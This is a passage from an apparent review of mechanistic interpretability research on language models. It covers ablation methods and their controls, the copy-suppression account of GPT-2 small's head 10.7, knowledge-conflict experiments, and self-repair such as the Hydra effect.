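Accuracy can also miss an effect. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where accuracy could drop a long way but would not show a loss of confidence too small to change the model's first choice. The log-probability of the right answer still varied on both tasks, averaging −0.83 nats on copying (a probability of about 44%) and −7.44 nats on addition. Huang used this measure for everything that followed.

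Huang then tested whether the most important heads stayed important on new data, choosing five heads on one half of the copying examples and testing them on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average effect was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five. Huang's same-layer comparison matters because four of the five were in the first two layers, where ablating any head might do more damage than ablating one picked from the whole model.

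This is good evidence that the effect is real, but it is little evidence of the heads' role. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical on the two halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so five heads from the top of one half's ranking were bound to beat random sets on the other half.

Huang then tested whether the heads mattered specifically for copying by subtracting their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so about two thirds of the damage also appeared on addition, which doesn't involve repeated words. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least that large often enough to give p = 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the heads still had a larger effect than the controls, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274.

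In DistilGPT2 the same procedure found specificity, with a difference of 0.492 nats and p = 0.001, so the failure in GPT-2 small doesn't show that ablation can never establish a task-specific effect. Addition is also an awkward comparison because the model can't do it. A head that affects the probability of numbers in general would appear to contribute to arithmetic. A second control task that the model performs well would have made the result easier to interpret.

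### Why zero and mean ablation disagree

Huang used zero ablation throughout and noted that a head's output would never be exactly zero in normal operation. Mean ablation might have produced a different ranking. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of the heads that appear when models learn to reason, write a head's output as

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is its average over a reference set of prompts and δ(x) is the part that depends on the current one. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation only δ(x). If a head writes nearly the same large vector on every prompt and later components rely on it, zero ablation will make the head look essential and mean ablation will make it look irrelevant. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The first is whether the model needs the head's output at all, and the second is whether it needs the information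 that the output carries about this prompt.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) measured how closely zero and mean ablation agree. They ablated single coordinates of the residual stream rather than heads, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of coordinates that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ablated them, and tested whether the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in new pairs. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. The methods agreed so closely in the five models because average activations there were almost zero, so replacing an activation with its mean was nearly the same as replacing it with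 zero. In GPT-2 XL, the averages often differed significantly from zero.

The choice of replacement also affected the control condition. Zeroing the selected coordinates cost 7.61 points of accuracy on average, and zeroing random ones cost 1.68. With mean ablation the figures were 7.88 and 5.82. The damage from the selected coordinates hardly changed, but their lead over random ones shrank from 5.93 points to 2.06. Someone who reported only the first number in each pair would have concluded that the choice of method made no difference. (This version of mean ablation was crude, since it gave every ablated coordinate the same value, an average over all coordinates in all layers.)

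A replacement value can also do harm by supplying wrong information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes this effect, called spoofing, from deletion, the loss of what a component conveyed about the input. In spoofing, the new value leads the rest of the model to process the input as if it were a different one, or puts the rest of the model in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant value that does the least damage. Any constant removes all of the component's information about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing.

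For the median component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling ablation. By this measure, most of the damage measured with the standard methods for a typical component comes from the replacement itself. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful intervention, which takes the replacement from a matching sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for the optimal constant.

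Zero and mean ablation sometimes agree when the effect is large. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five heads that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3, while both methods lowered scores on general tasks by about one point. Ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation nearly as large. This result is much harder to attribute to the choice of replacement value, and it has the task specificity that Huang looked for in GPT-2 small.

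Mean ablation needs a suitable set of prompts to average over. Park and colleagues couldn't find a good one for competition mathematics, where prompts differ in length, subject and stage of reasoning. In a pilot on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mean ablation lowered the score on one competition from about 60 to about 50, both for five heads they had linked to reasoning and for five heads from the base model's circuit. They used zero ablation instead, and treat its results only as evidence of what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely.

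Their results also show how easily a group of heads can look harmful. In a seven-billion-parameter model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 53.3%, which by itself would make them interfering heads. But zeroing the base model's heads raised the score by the same amount, and zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions raised it to 50.0%. The test has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the trivia heads reduced the score to zero.

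To avoid ablating every head, some researchers have looked for other signs that a head is safe to remove. A head that attends mostly to the first token of the text usually has a very small output, so replacing that output should do little harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms this for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in three models of four to eight billion parameters. However, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that process sound and video as well as text, ablating heads with similar amounts of this attention had opposite effects on performance.

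### Controls of the same size

Random heads are an imperfect control, because removing one head may change the residual stream far more than removing another. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) addressed this by building a separate control for each ablation. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence step by step through a running state. Replacing a block's output x with its average x̄ adds the vector x̄ − x to the residual stream. For the control, Kousar and Zia added the same vector with its entries shuffled. This disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one, the difference is due to the content of the block's output.

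Ablating a single block of the smallest MambaVision model lowered its accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled controls did almost the same damage. Averaged over the twelve blocks, the difference due to content was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016, and ablation did significantly more harm than the control at only one block. The location of the disturbance mattered more. Disturbances of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 points at one Mamba block. Ranking the blocks by ablation damage would therefore mostly have shown how fragile the network is at each position. In MambaVision the attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks within a stage, so the experiment can't determine whether position or block type makes the difference.

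The method can detect when content matters. Real and shuffled ablation differed significantly in seven of twelve layers of DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, and in eight of twelve blocks of Swin-T, another such classifier. Shuffled ablation was sometimes more harmful, as in DeiT-Small's first layer, where it caused a drop of 10.1 points and real ablation a drop of only 1.4. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because ablating a single block there does so little damage. Relative to total damage, the content effect on accuracy was about as large in the smallest MambaVision model (0.20) as in Swin-T (0.24), and much larger in DeiT-Small (0.91), where a value of 1 means that the content effects are as large as the damage.

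Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest model at once reduced performance by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled disturbances at the same six blocks reduced it by 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle within each stage so that the disturbances could still add up. Most of the damage from removing the group was therefore due to the loss of content whose effect barely showed up in single ablations. Across three model sizes and both types of block, removing a whole group reduced performance by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single effects. Other blocks can evidently make up for the loss of one, much as later components do in the self-repair of language models.

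### What a careful ablation licenses

Huang ranks claims about a component from weakest to strongest: it correlates with a behaviour, researchers can decode relevant information from it, intervening on it changes the behaviour, its contribution is specific to that behaviour, and it has a particular role in the mechanism. The five heads in GPT-2 small meet the standard for an intervention effect. Those in DistilGPT2 also show specificity, relative to one control task. Huang doesn't claim that either set performs the copying. Showing that would take further evidence, such as activation patching or tests of how a head's output depends on the input.

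Intervention effects are still useful. In GPT-2 small, zeroing one of the five heads lowers the log-probability of the right word by about 0.41 nats on new copying prompts, far more than zeroing other heads in the same layers. This claim specifies the replacement value, measure, task and comparison, and changing any of them could change the result. It is enough for an engineer who wants to know what removing the head will do. A size-matched control could also show that the damage comes from losing the head's output and not merely from disturbing the network at that point.

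Claims that a component does nothing need the same care, since an ablation without effect shows only that the component is redundant given the rest of the model. Role labels also need qualifying, because a head can be labelled "interfering" in one run and "facilitating" in the next. Repeated fits show how often each label occurs, but researchers have to find out what the head writes and which other components respond to it to explain why the label changes.

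## One attention head and its four labels

Researchers have given head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (L10H7 in the literature) four labels. Three describe what it does on narrow tasks, but they differ on whether it helps the model. The fourth, copy suppression, comes from a study of the head's weights and its behaviour on ordinary text, and can explain the other three.

### Three tasks, three labels

Wang and colleagues called the head a negative name mover because of its effect on the IOI task. They also repeated their copying test with the sign of the head's output reversed. In 98% of samples, the name at the attended position was among the five tokens whose logits the head would lower most, compared with 12% for an average head. They guessed that such heads help the model hedge, which reduces the loss from its wrong answers. Causal head gating would probably label a head like this "interfering"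 on the IOI task.

The second label, anti-induction head, comes from tests on repeated sequences of random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it and raise that token's probability. After "A B … A", an induction head promotes B. An anti-induction head also attends to B but lowers its probability. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models on this behaviour, and head 10.7 ranked highest.

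On both tasks the head lowers the right answer's score, but on a third it helps the model reach the right answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer on 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, supplied almost 70% of the direct effects that favoured the true answer over the copied one. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised that share to about 50%.

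*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls these "factual recall heads" and attributes the label to Ortu and colleagues. Ortu and colleagues had found that the heads don't retrieve facts, despite the label. Both heads attend to "Google" and lower its logit, and neither raises the logit of "Apple" much. Ortu and colleagues noted that this agreed with the account McDougall and colleagues had published the year before.

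### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues wanted to describe what head 10.7 does across all the text GPT-2 small might process. They proposed a mechanism with three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the logit of a second "Adobe", and the text continues with "passwords".

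The same operation produces the results on all three narrow tasks:

| Text | Token that earlier components predict | Is it right? | Effect of lowering its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI sentence | The name that appears once | Yes | Harmful |
| Repeated random tokens | The next token in the sequence | Yes | Harmful |
| False statement, then a repeat | The false answer | No | Helpful |
| "All's fair in love and" | "love" | No | Helpful |

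In the IOI task, the name movers supply the prediction. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name mover outputs that head 10.7 receives with outputs from sentences with unrelated names. The head then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference of 0.08. So it normally attends to the right name because the name movers have predicted it.

On ordinary web text, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which together accounted for half of its total benefit. They found all three steps in 80% of the sample. In these cases, the same token from the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

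### What the two percentages measure

McDougall and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the head's weights. Let e_s be the vector that represents token s after the first MLP block, and u_t the unembedding vector of token t. They calculated two numbers for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary of about 50,000:

change in the logit of t when the head attends to s = u_t · W_OV e_s

attention to s when the model predicts t = u_t · W_QK e_s

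W_QK is the matrix the head uses to compare queries with keys. Both formulas leave out the rescaling of the vectors, and the second gives a raw score, before the head turns its scores into weights that sum to one.

The first formula describes the output-value part of the head. For 84.70% of tokens s, s itself was among the ten tokens whose logits the head would lower most if it attended only to s. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". Rare and common tokens count equally in this percentage, and the calculation assumes that the attended position contains information about only one token. The result was similar on real text, where a token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

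The second formula describes the query-key part. For 95.72% of tokens t, the token with the highest attention score out of the whole vocabulary was t itself. For example, if the residual stream contained only a prediction of "love", the head would attend to "love" more than to any other token.

McDougall and colleagues had to rule out a simpler explanation of the second result. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might only be matching the current token with earlier copies of itself. They repeated the calculation with the representation of an input token, e_t, as the query. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to what the model is predicting.

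### Keeping only the mechanism

To measure how much of the head's effect on real text comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. Their ablation has two parts:

- At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced what it wrote from all other tokens with an average.
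- From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token itself.

At "and" in "All's fair in love and", this keeps the head's suppression of "love" and discards the rest.

They compared the predictions of the altered and intact models using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

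1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head mean-ablated)

where each D is the average divergence from the intact model. The result was 76.9%. Both ablations alter only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its influence on prediction error. Restricting only which tokens the head writes from preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. Copy suppression also explained more when the head mattered more, reaching 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablation changed the predictions most.

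The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues got 82% for the head's average effect on prediction error, but only 45% for the average size of its effect on individual predictions, ignoring whether it helped or harmed. They point out that KL divergence gives little weight to changes in a token's probability when that probability is very low, even if the token is correct.

The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but some of its 76.9% may be what this kind of ablation preserves for any late head. The case for copy suppression is strong because the ablation, the weights and the examples from real text all support it.

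### What remains unexplained

The account is weakest at explaining when the head attends. McDougall and colleagues checked their idealised version of attention on the predictions where the head helped most. When they reduced the attended tokens to the simple representations used in the weight analysis, the head's attention to its main targets fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Reducing the query to only a prediction of the attended token also lowered attention in many cases. The rest of the query evidently matters, but McDougall and colleagues could not say what it represents.

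The ablation that gave 76.9% avoids this problem because it uses the attention weights from the intact model. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention from the model's predictions alone and left the head's output unrestricted, which preserved only 25% of the head's effect. The figure rose to 61% when they grouped related words together and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think these are mostly cases of copy suppression that their approximation fails to detect, rather than a separate function.

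The head also suppresses close relatives of the token it attends to. In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

McDougall and colleagues did not establish why training produces such a head. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the guess that the head helps the model hedge. The head might instead have developed to correct crude copying by earlier layers. The researchers also considered whether it compensates for a side effect of using one matrix for input and output tokens, but they found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

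Nor does the head help every time. It lowers prediction error on average, but it harms almost as many individual predictions as it improves.

### Putting true statements in the prompt

In Ortu and colleagues' prompts, the answer available for copying was always false, so a head that suppresses falsehoods would behave the same way as one that suppresses copying. Campregher and colleagues separated the two accounts by replacing each false statement with a true one. For example, a prompt would state that the official language of Australia is English, instead of Indonesian, and then ask the model to complete the same sentence. Strengthening the heads should make little difference if they suppress only what contradicts the facts the model has learned, but should reduce the number of correct answers if they suppress copying in general.

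GPT-2 small gave steadily fewer correct answers as Campregher and colleagues strengthened the attention of heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the stated answer. Its accuracy was below 90% when they multiplied that attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. They also strengthened three similar heads in Pythia-6.9B. At a factor of ten, its accuracy was also below 70%, and most of its other responses were "the" or "also".

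Because the intervention multiplies existing attention, it would do little to a head that did not attend to true statements. The result therefore shows that the heads attend to true answers as well as false ones, and that this attention works against the answer. It doesn't show how strongly they suppress true answers at normal strength. Part of the fall could also come from general disruption. On the original prompts, strengthening random heads in the same layers by up to ten times had little effect, but that control did not include the prompts with true statements.

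Campregher and colleagues reproduced the earlier measurements but rejected the inference that the two heads select for truth. On 10,000 of the original prompts, they got 412 true answers with the heads at normal strength, 65 with the heads' attention to the false answer removed, and 5,032 with that attention multiplied by five. The weight analysis had already given a reason to doubt the inference, since lowering the logit of whichever token a head attends to requires no information about truth. But deciding between the two accounts took a new behavioural test, on prompts where they predict different results.

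The original prompts had another flaw that made the heads look more involved in recalling facts. In 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject's name contained the right answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Once the heads suppressed the false company, the model could copy the true one from the name. With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts, but on only 23% of the prompts without such a hint. On 45% of the prompts without a hint, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one, so suppressing the false answer was often not enough to produce the true one.

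### Different prompts and subjects

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) also repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that even without the false sentence in front, GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 statements. On a corrected set of 6,098 prompts, strengthening the two heads by a factor of five still raised the share of true answers from 4.98% to 46.15%. This share counts only prompts on which the model gave one of the two answers.

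The size of the effect depended on the wording. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with "Review", strengthening the heads gave 30.83% true answers, and with "Validate" it gave 50.16%. Turning the second sentence into a question raised the share to 49.8% by itself, about as much as strengthening the heads did. Strengthening the heads on these questions reduced copied answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. So on most of the prompts where the model stopped copying, it gave neither the copied answer nor the true one, as we would expect if the heads suppress copies but don't recall facts.

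The result also depended on the prompt's subject. After Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the heads, GPT-2 small still copied the false answer more often than it gave the true one in every category except vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. Prompts about vehicles and computers mostly ask which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's name.

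Campregher and colleagues found that the kind of answer, such as a place or a language, changed the heads' contributions much more than the kind of subject did. In GPT-2 small, the most influential heads contributed in every category, though by different amounts. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads had a large effect for one kind of answer and almost none for another. Head 24.5 favoured the copied answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was only 0.03, so an analysis of the full set would have missed it. Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but note that confirming this would require comparing several sizes of the same model.

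*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) challenges the division of heads into "memory heads" and "context heads". Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, summarise its finding that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge changes slightly. They also tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that rewording the question alone could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points. A label based on one prompt template may therefore depend as much on the template as on the head.

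### Similar heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the query-key analysis on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three with the strongest effect against the right answer in the IOI task.

In Pythia models, similar heads help with the same task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier components strongly predict both names, and the copy suppression heads then weaken the prediction of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

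In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed such heads through the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. In each finished model, they chose the head that hurt performance on the IOI task most when replaced by its average output. All three heads attended to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered its logit. Replacing them reduced the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 respectively, although the models still preferred the right name on most prompts.

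Early in training, all three models tended for a time to predict the repeated name over the right one. At the lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name the higher logit on only 31.7% of prompts. Other heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention. A thousand training steps later, that head directed 85% of its attention there, and the model had begun to recover. Dahiya and Blondin put the suppressing head's final weights into the early model, which raised its average logit difference from −0.753 to 0.849. Across the three models, this replacement closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the finished model.

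This order of development fits the idea that suppression corrects earlier copying. McDougall and colleagues had proposed checking the timing this way. But Dahiya and Blondin caution that they haven't shown why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data.

There is less evidence from larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues looked for a few heads that control whether the model copies a false statement. They switched off the head that most favoured the copied answer and, separately, strengthened the two that most favoured the true one. Both were only mildly effective, with the share of true answers rising from 15% to 22%. Either the larger model spreads this control over more heads, or the search missed the important ones because it relied on direct effects.

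*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports a head in Gemma 3-12B, head 31.13, that may be related to head 10.7. When a prompt negates a question, the model has to abandon its original answer. Head 31.13 reads that answer from the prompt and lowers its probability. When the researchers replaced what the head writes from the answer's tokens with what it writes without the negation, the answer's log-probability rose by 0.129 nats. The head's effect resembles the last step of copy suppression, but here the negation changes the head's output. To show that it is a copy suppression head, researchers would have to test whether it also responds to predicted copies in ordinary text.

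## When other components compensate for an ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference on the IOI task fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the correct name to the output. They then repeated their path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads, the backup name movers, were writing the correct name instead. The two negative name movers also lowered the correct name's logit less than before.

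Self-repair occurs when later components change what they contribute after an ablation and partly restore the behaviour. An ablation score therefore combines the loss of a component's own output with the response of everything after it. If the response makes up for most of the loss, the component looks unimportant. Removing the name movers as a group would by itself have suggested that they hardly matter. Wang and colleagues knew that these heads mattered because they had already measured the heads' direct effects and tested what their weights copy.

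### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a much larger model on a different task. They used a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. One prompt was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball".

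For every attention layer and MLP block, one study used direct logit attribution to estimate the direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction, and resampling ablation with values from 15 other prompts to estimate the total effect. On most prompts and at most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and outside the last few layers the two were only weakly correlated. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation removes what the layer writes and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

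To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and remeasured the direct effect of every other layer. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, the direct effect of attention layer 20 grew, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In the intact model, several late MLP blocks lower the logit of the top prediction, which the paper calls erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less.

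Both changes raise the logit, but by different mechanisms, which the paper illustrates with a simple model. Suppose a layer writes x and a later part always writes the negative of the layer's output. The sum is zero with or without the layer, so ablating the layer has no effect. Now suppose the later part instead writes nothing while the layer is intact and writes x when the layer is ablated. The sum is then x in both cases, so ablation again has no effect. The same ablation result can therefore occur whether the network always cancels the layer's output or can replace it.

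Over the full set of prompts, compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the later response accounted for 92% of the variance. After ablations in earlier layers, later attention layers did much of the compensating, but after ablations at layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP blocks erasing less than usual.

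Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, and it still compensated for ablations. McGrath and colleagues guess that training updates occasionally break a component and so have the same effect as dropout, but they did not test this.

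### Self-repair on ordinary text

The IOI and Counterfact prompts are narrow tasks, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens of the Pile, a large training collection. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and defined

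self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For each head, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. On average, later components partly compensated for the ablation of many heads in the later layers, in models of different sizes and families. But the amount of compensation varied a lot between tokens. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head's whole effect on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M has substantial direct effects, but their size on a given token did not predict what ablation would do there. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic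 explanation".

They did identify two mechanisms that contribute to it. One is layer normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that helps predict the right token usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it tends to make the stream shorter. The factor drops to S′, and the model scales up whatever remains:

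change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's effect leaves 14.5, which the change in scaling raises to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scaling has offset more than half of the head's effect, although no other component's output has changed.

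In Pythia-160M, only this normalisation comes after the heads in the last layer, so its effect can be isolated there. Zero-ablating one of those heads sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. For another of those heads, on the tokens where it mattered most, normalisation scaled up what remained in 91% of cases with resampling ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Averaged over many layers and models, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because the fraction varies so much from token to token.

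The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP block, offset at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. It was not always the same neuron. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

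Attention heads can compensate in the same way. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the indirect object identification (IOI) task to copy suppression, because ablating the name mover heads leaves less of a prediction to suppress. The remaining 61% would come from other mechanisms, such as the backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest that backup heads may not be a separate kind of head. On ordinary text, some of them move names without any ablation. Backup heads also began to move names in the IOI task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Perhaps each of these heads copies a name if no earlier head has done so. This would fit a broader hypothesis that successive layers refine a running prediction of the next token. The hypothesis doesn't explain every case, since other components don't seem to compensate when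 induction heads, for example, are ablated.

### Can circuit discovery tolerate it?

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less damaging to circuit discovery than it looks. To build a circuit, researchers need to know whether a component belongs in it, not the exact size of its effect. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, so researchers will usually still include them even if ablation understates their effects by half.

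This defence depends on repair being partial. Rushing and Nanda accept that repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts, which most circuit studies use. They also note that components near the cutoff could end up on the wrong side of it if the network compensates for some more than others. The defence is therefore reasonable for the most influential components, but it does not justify inferring a component's role from the size of its ablation effect.

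One recommendation is to avoid zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. Researchers can also hold the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation, or use path patching so that fewer later components receive the altered signal.

### Compensation as a fixed response

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, which earlier studies could not have found because an ablation tests only one size of disturbance. Testing one size can't show whether a component switches on after damage or always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore varied the disturbance along their dose scale, from +1 (intact) through 0 (no distinction between the two prompts) to −1 (swapped).

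The task was to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it stated. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The experiments used only the pairs that each model judged correctly, 478 to 598 per model. The score was the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

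In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict, and Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They then measured how the core affects "directions", their term for other units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. Each direction is a single neuron, a single output channel of an attention head, or a pattern obtained by decomposing a weight matrix.

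Each measurement combined two interventions:

1. They set the core to a chosen dose on one statement and to the mirror-image value on its partner.
2. With the core held there, they replaced a later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the verdict margin fell.

The fall is the direction's contribution, E. It is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues found that E follows approximately a straight line:

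E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose. The constant "own" is what the direction contributes at dose 0, when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, so it must come from information that reaches the direction by other routes. The slope γ, called the gain, is how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal. A direction with positive gain is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with negative gain is a counterweight, which works against it. The constant may differ between true and false statements, but the gain is the same for both.

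The core could influence 81 of the selected directions. Of these, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Among the other 13, seven showed no detectable response and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The versions of the four models without instruction training responded the same way, so instruction training didn't create the counterweights.

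Earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. Ahmad and colleagues think this is because those studies relied on direct logit attribution, which is less reliable further from the output. Their own measure of E is a total effect because later components can respond to the replaced activation.

### Reading one counterweight

Neuron 8773 in layer 31, the last layer of Mistral-7B, promotes words for "false". For true statements its fitted line is

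E(λ) = −0.40 − 0.40λ

In the intact model, at λ = +1, the line gives −0.80 logits and the measured value was −0.77, so the neuron opposes the right verdict. It also does so on false statements, by 0.75 logits, even though it promotes "false". This is because E compares the neuron's activation on a statement with its activation on the partner, and the neuron promotes "false" more strongly on true statements than on false ones.

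If we remove the core's distinction between true and false, at λ = 0, the neuron's opposition falls from 0.80 to 0.40 logits, so half of it came from the core and the rest comes from other sources. The neuron was already opposing the core in the intact model, and now it has less to oppose. A researcher whose ablation happened to have the same effect as setting λ to 0 might describe the 0.40-logit drop as compensation for the damage, even though the neuron has not taken on a new task.

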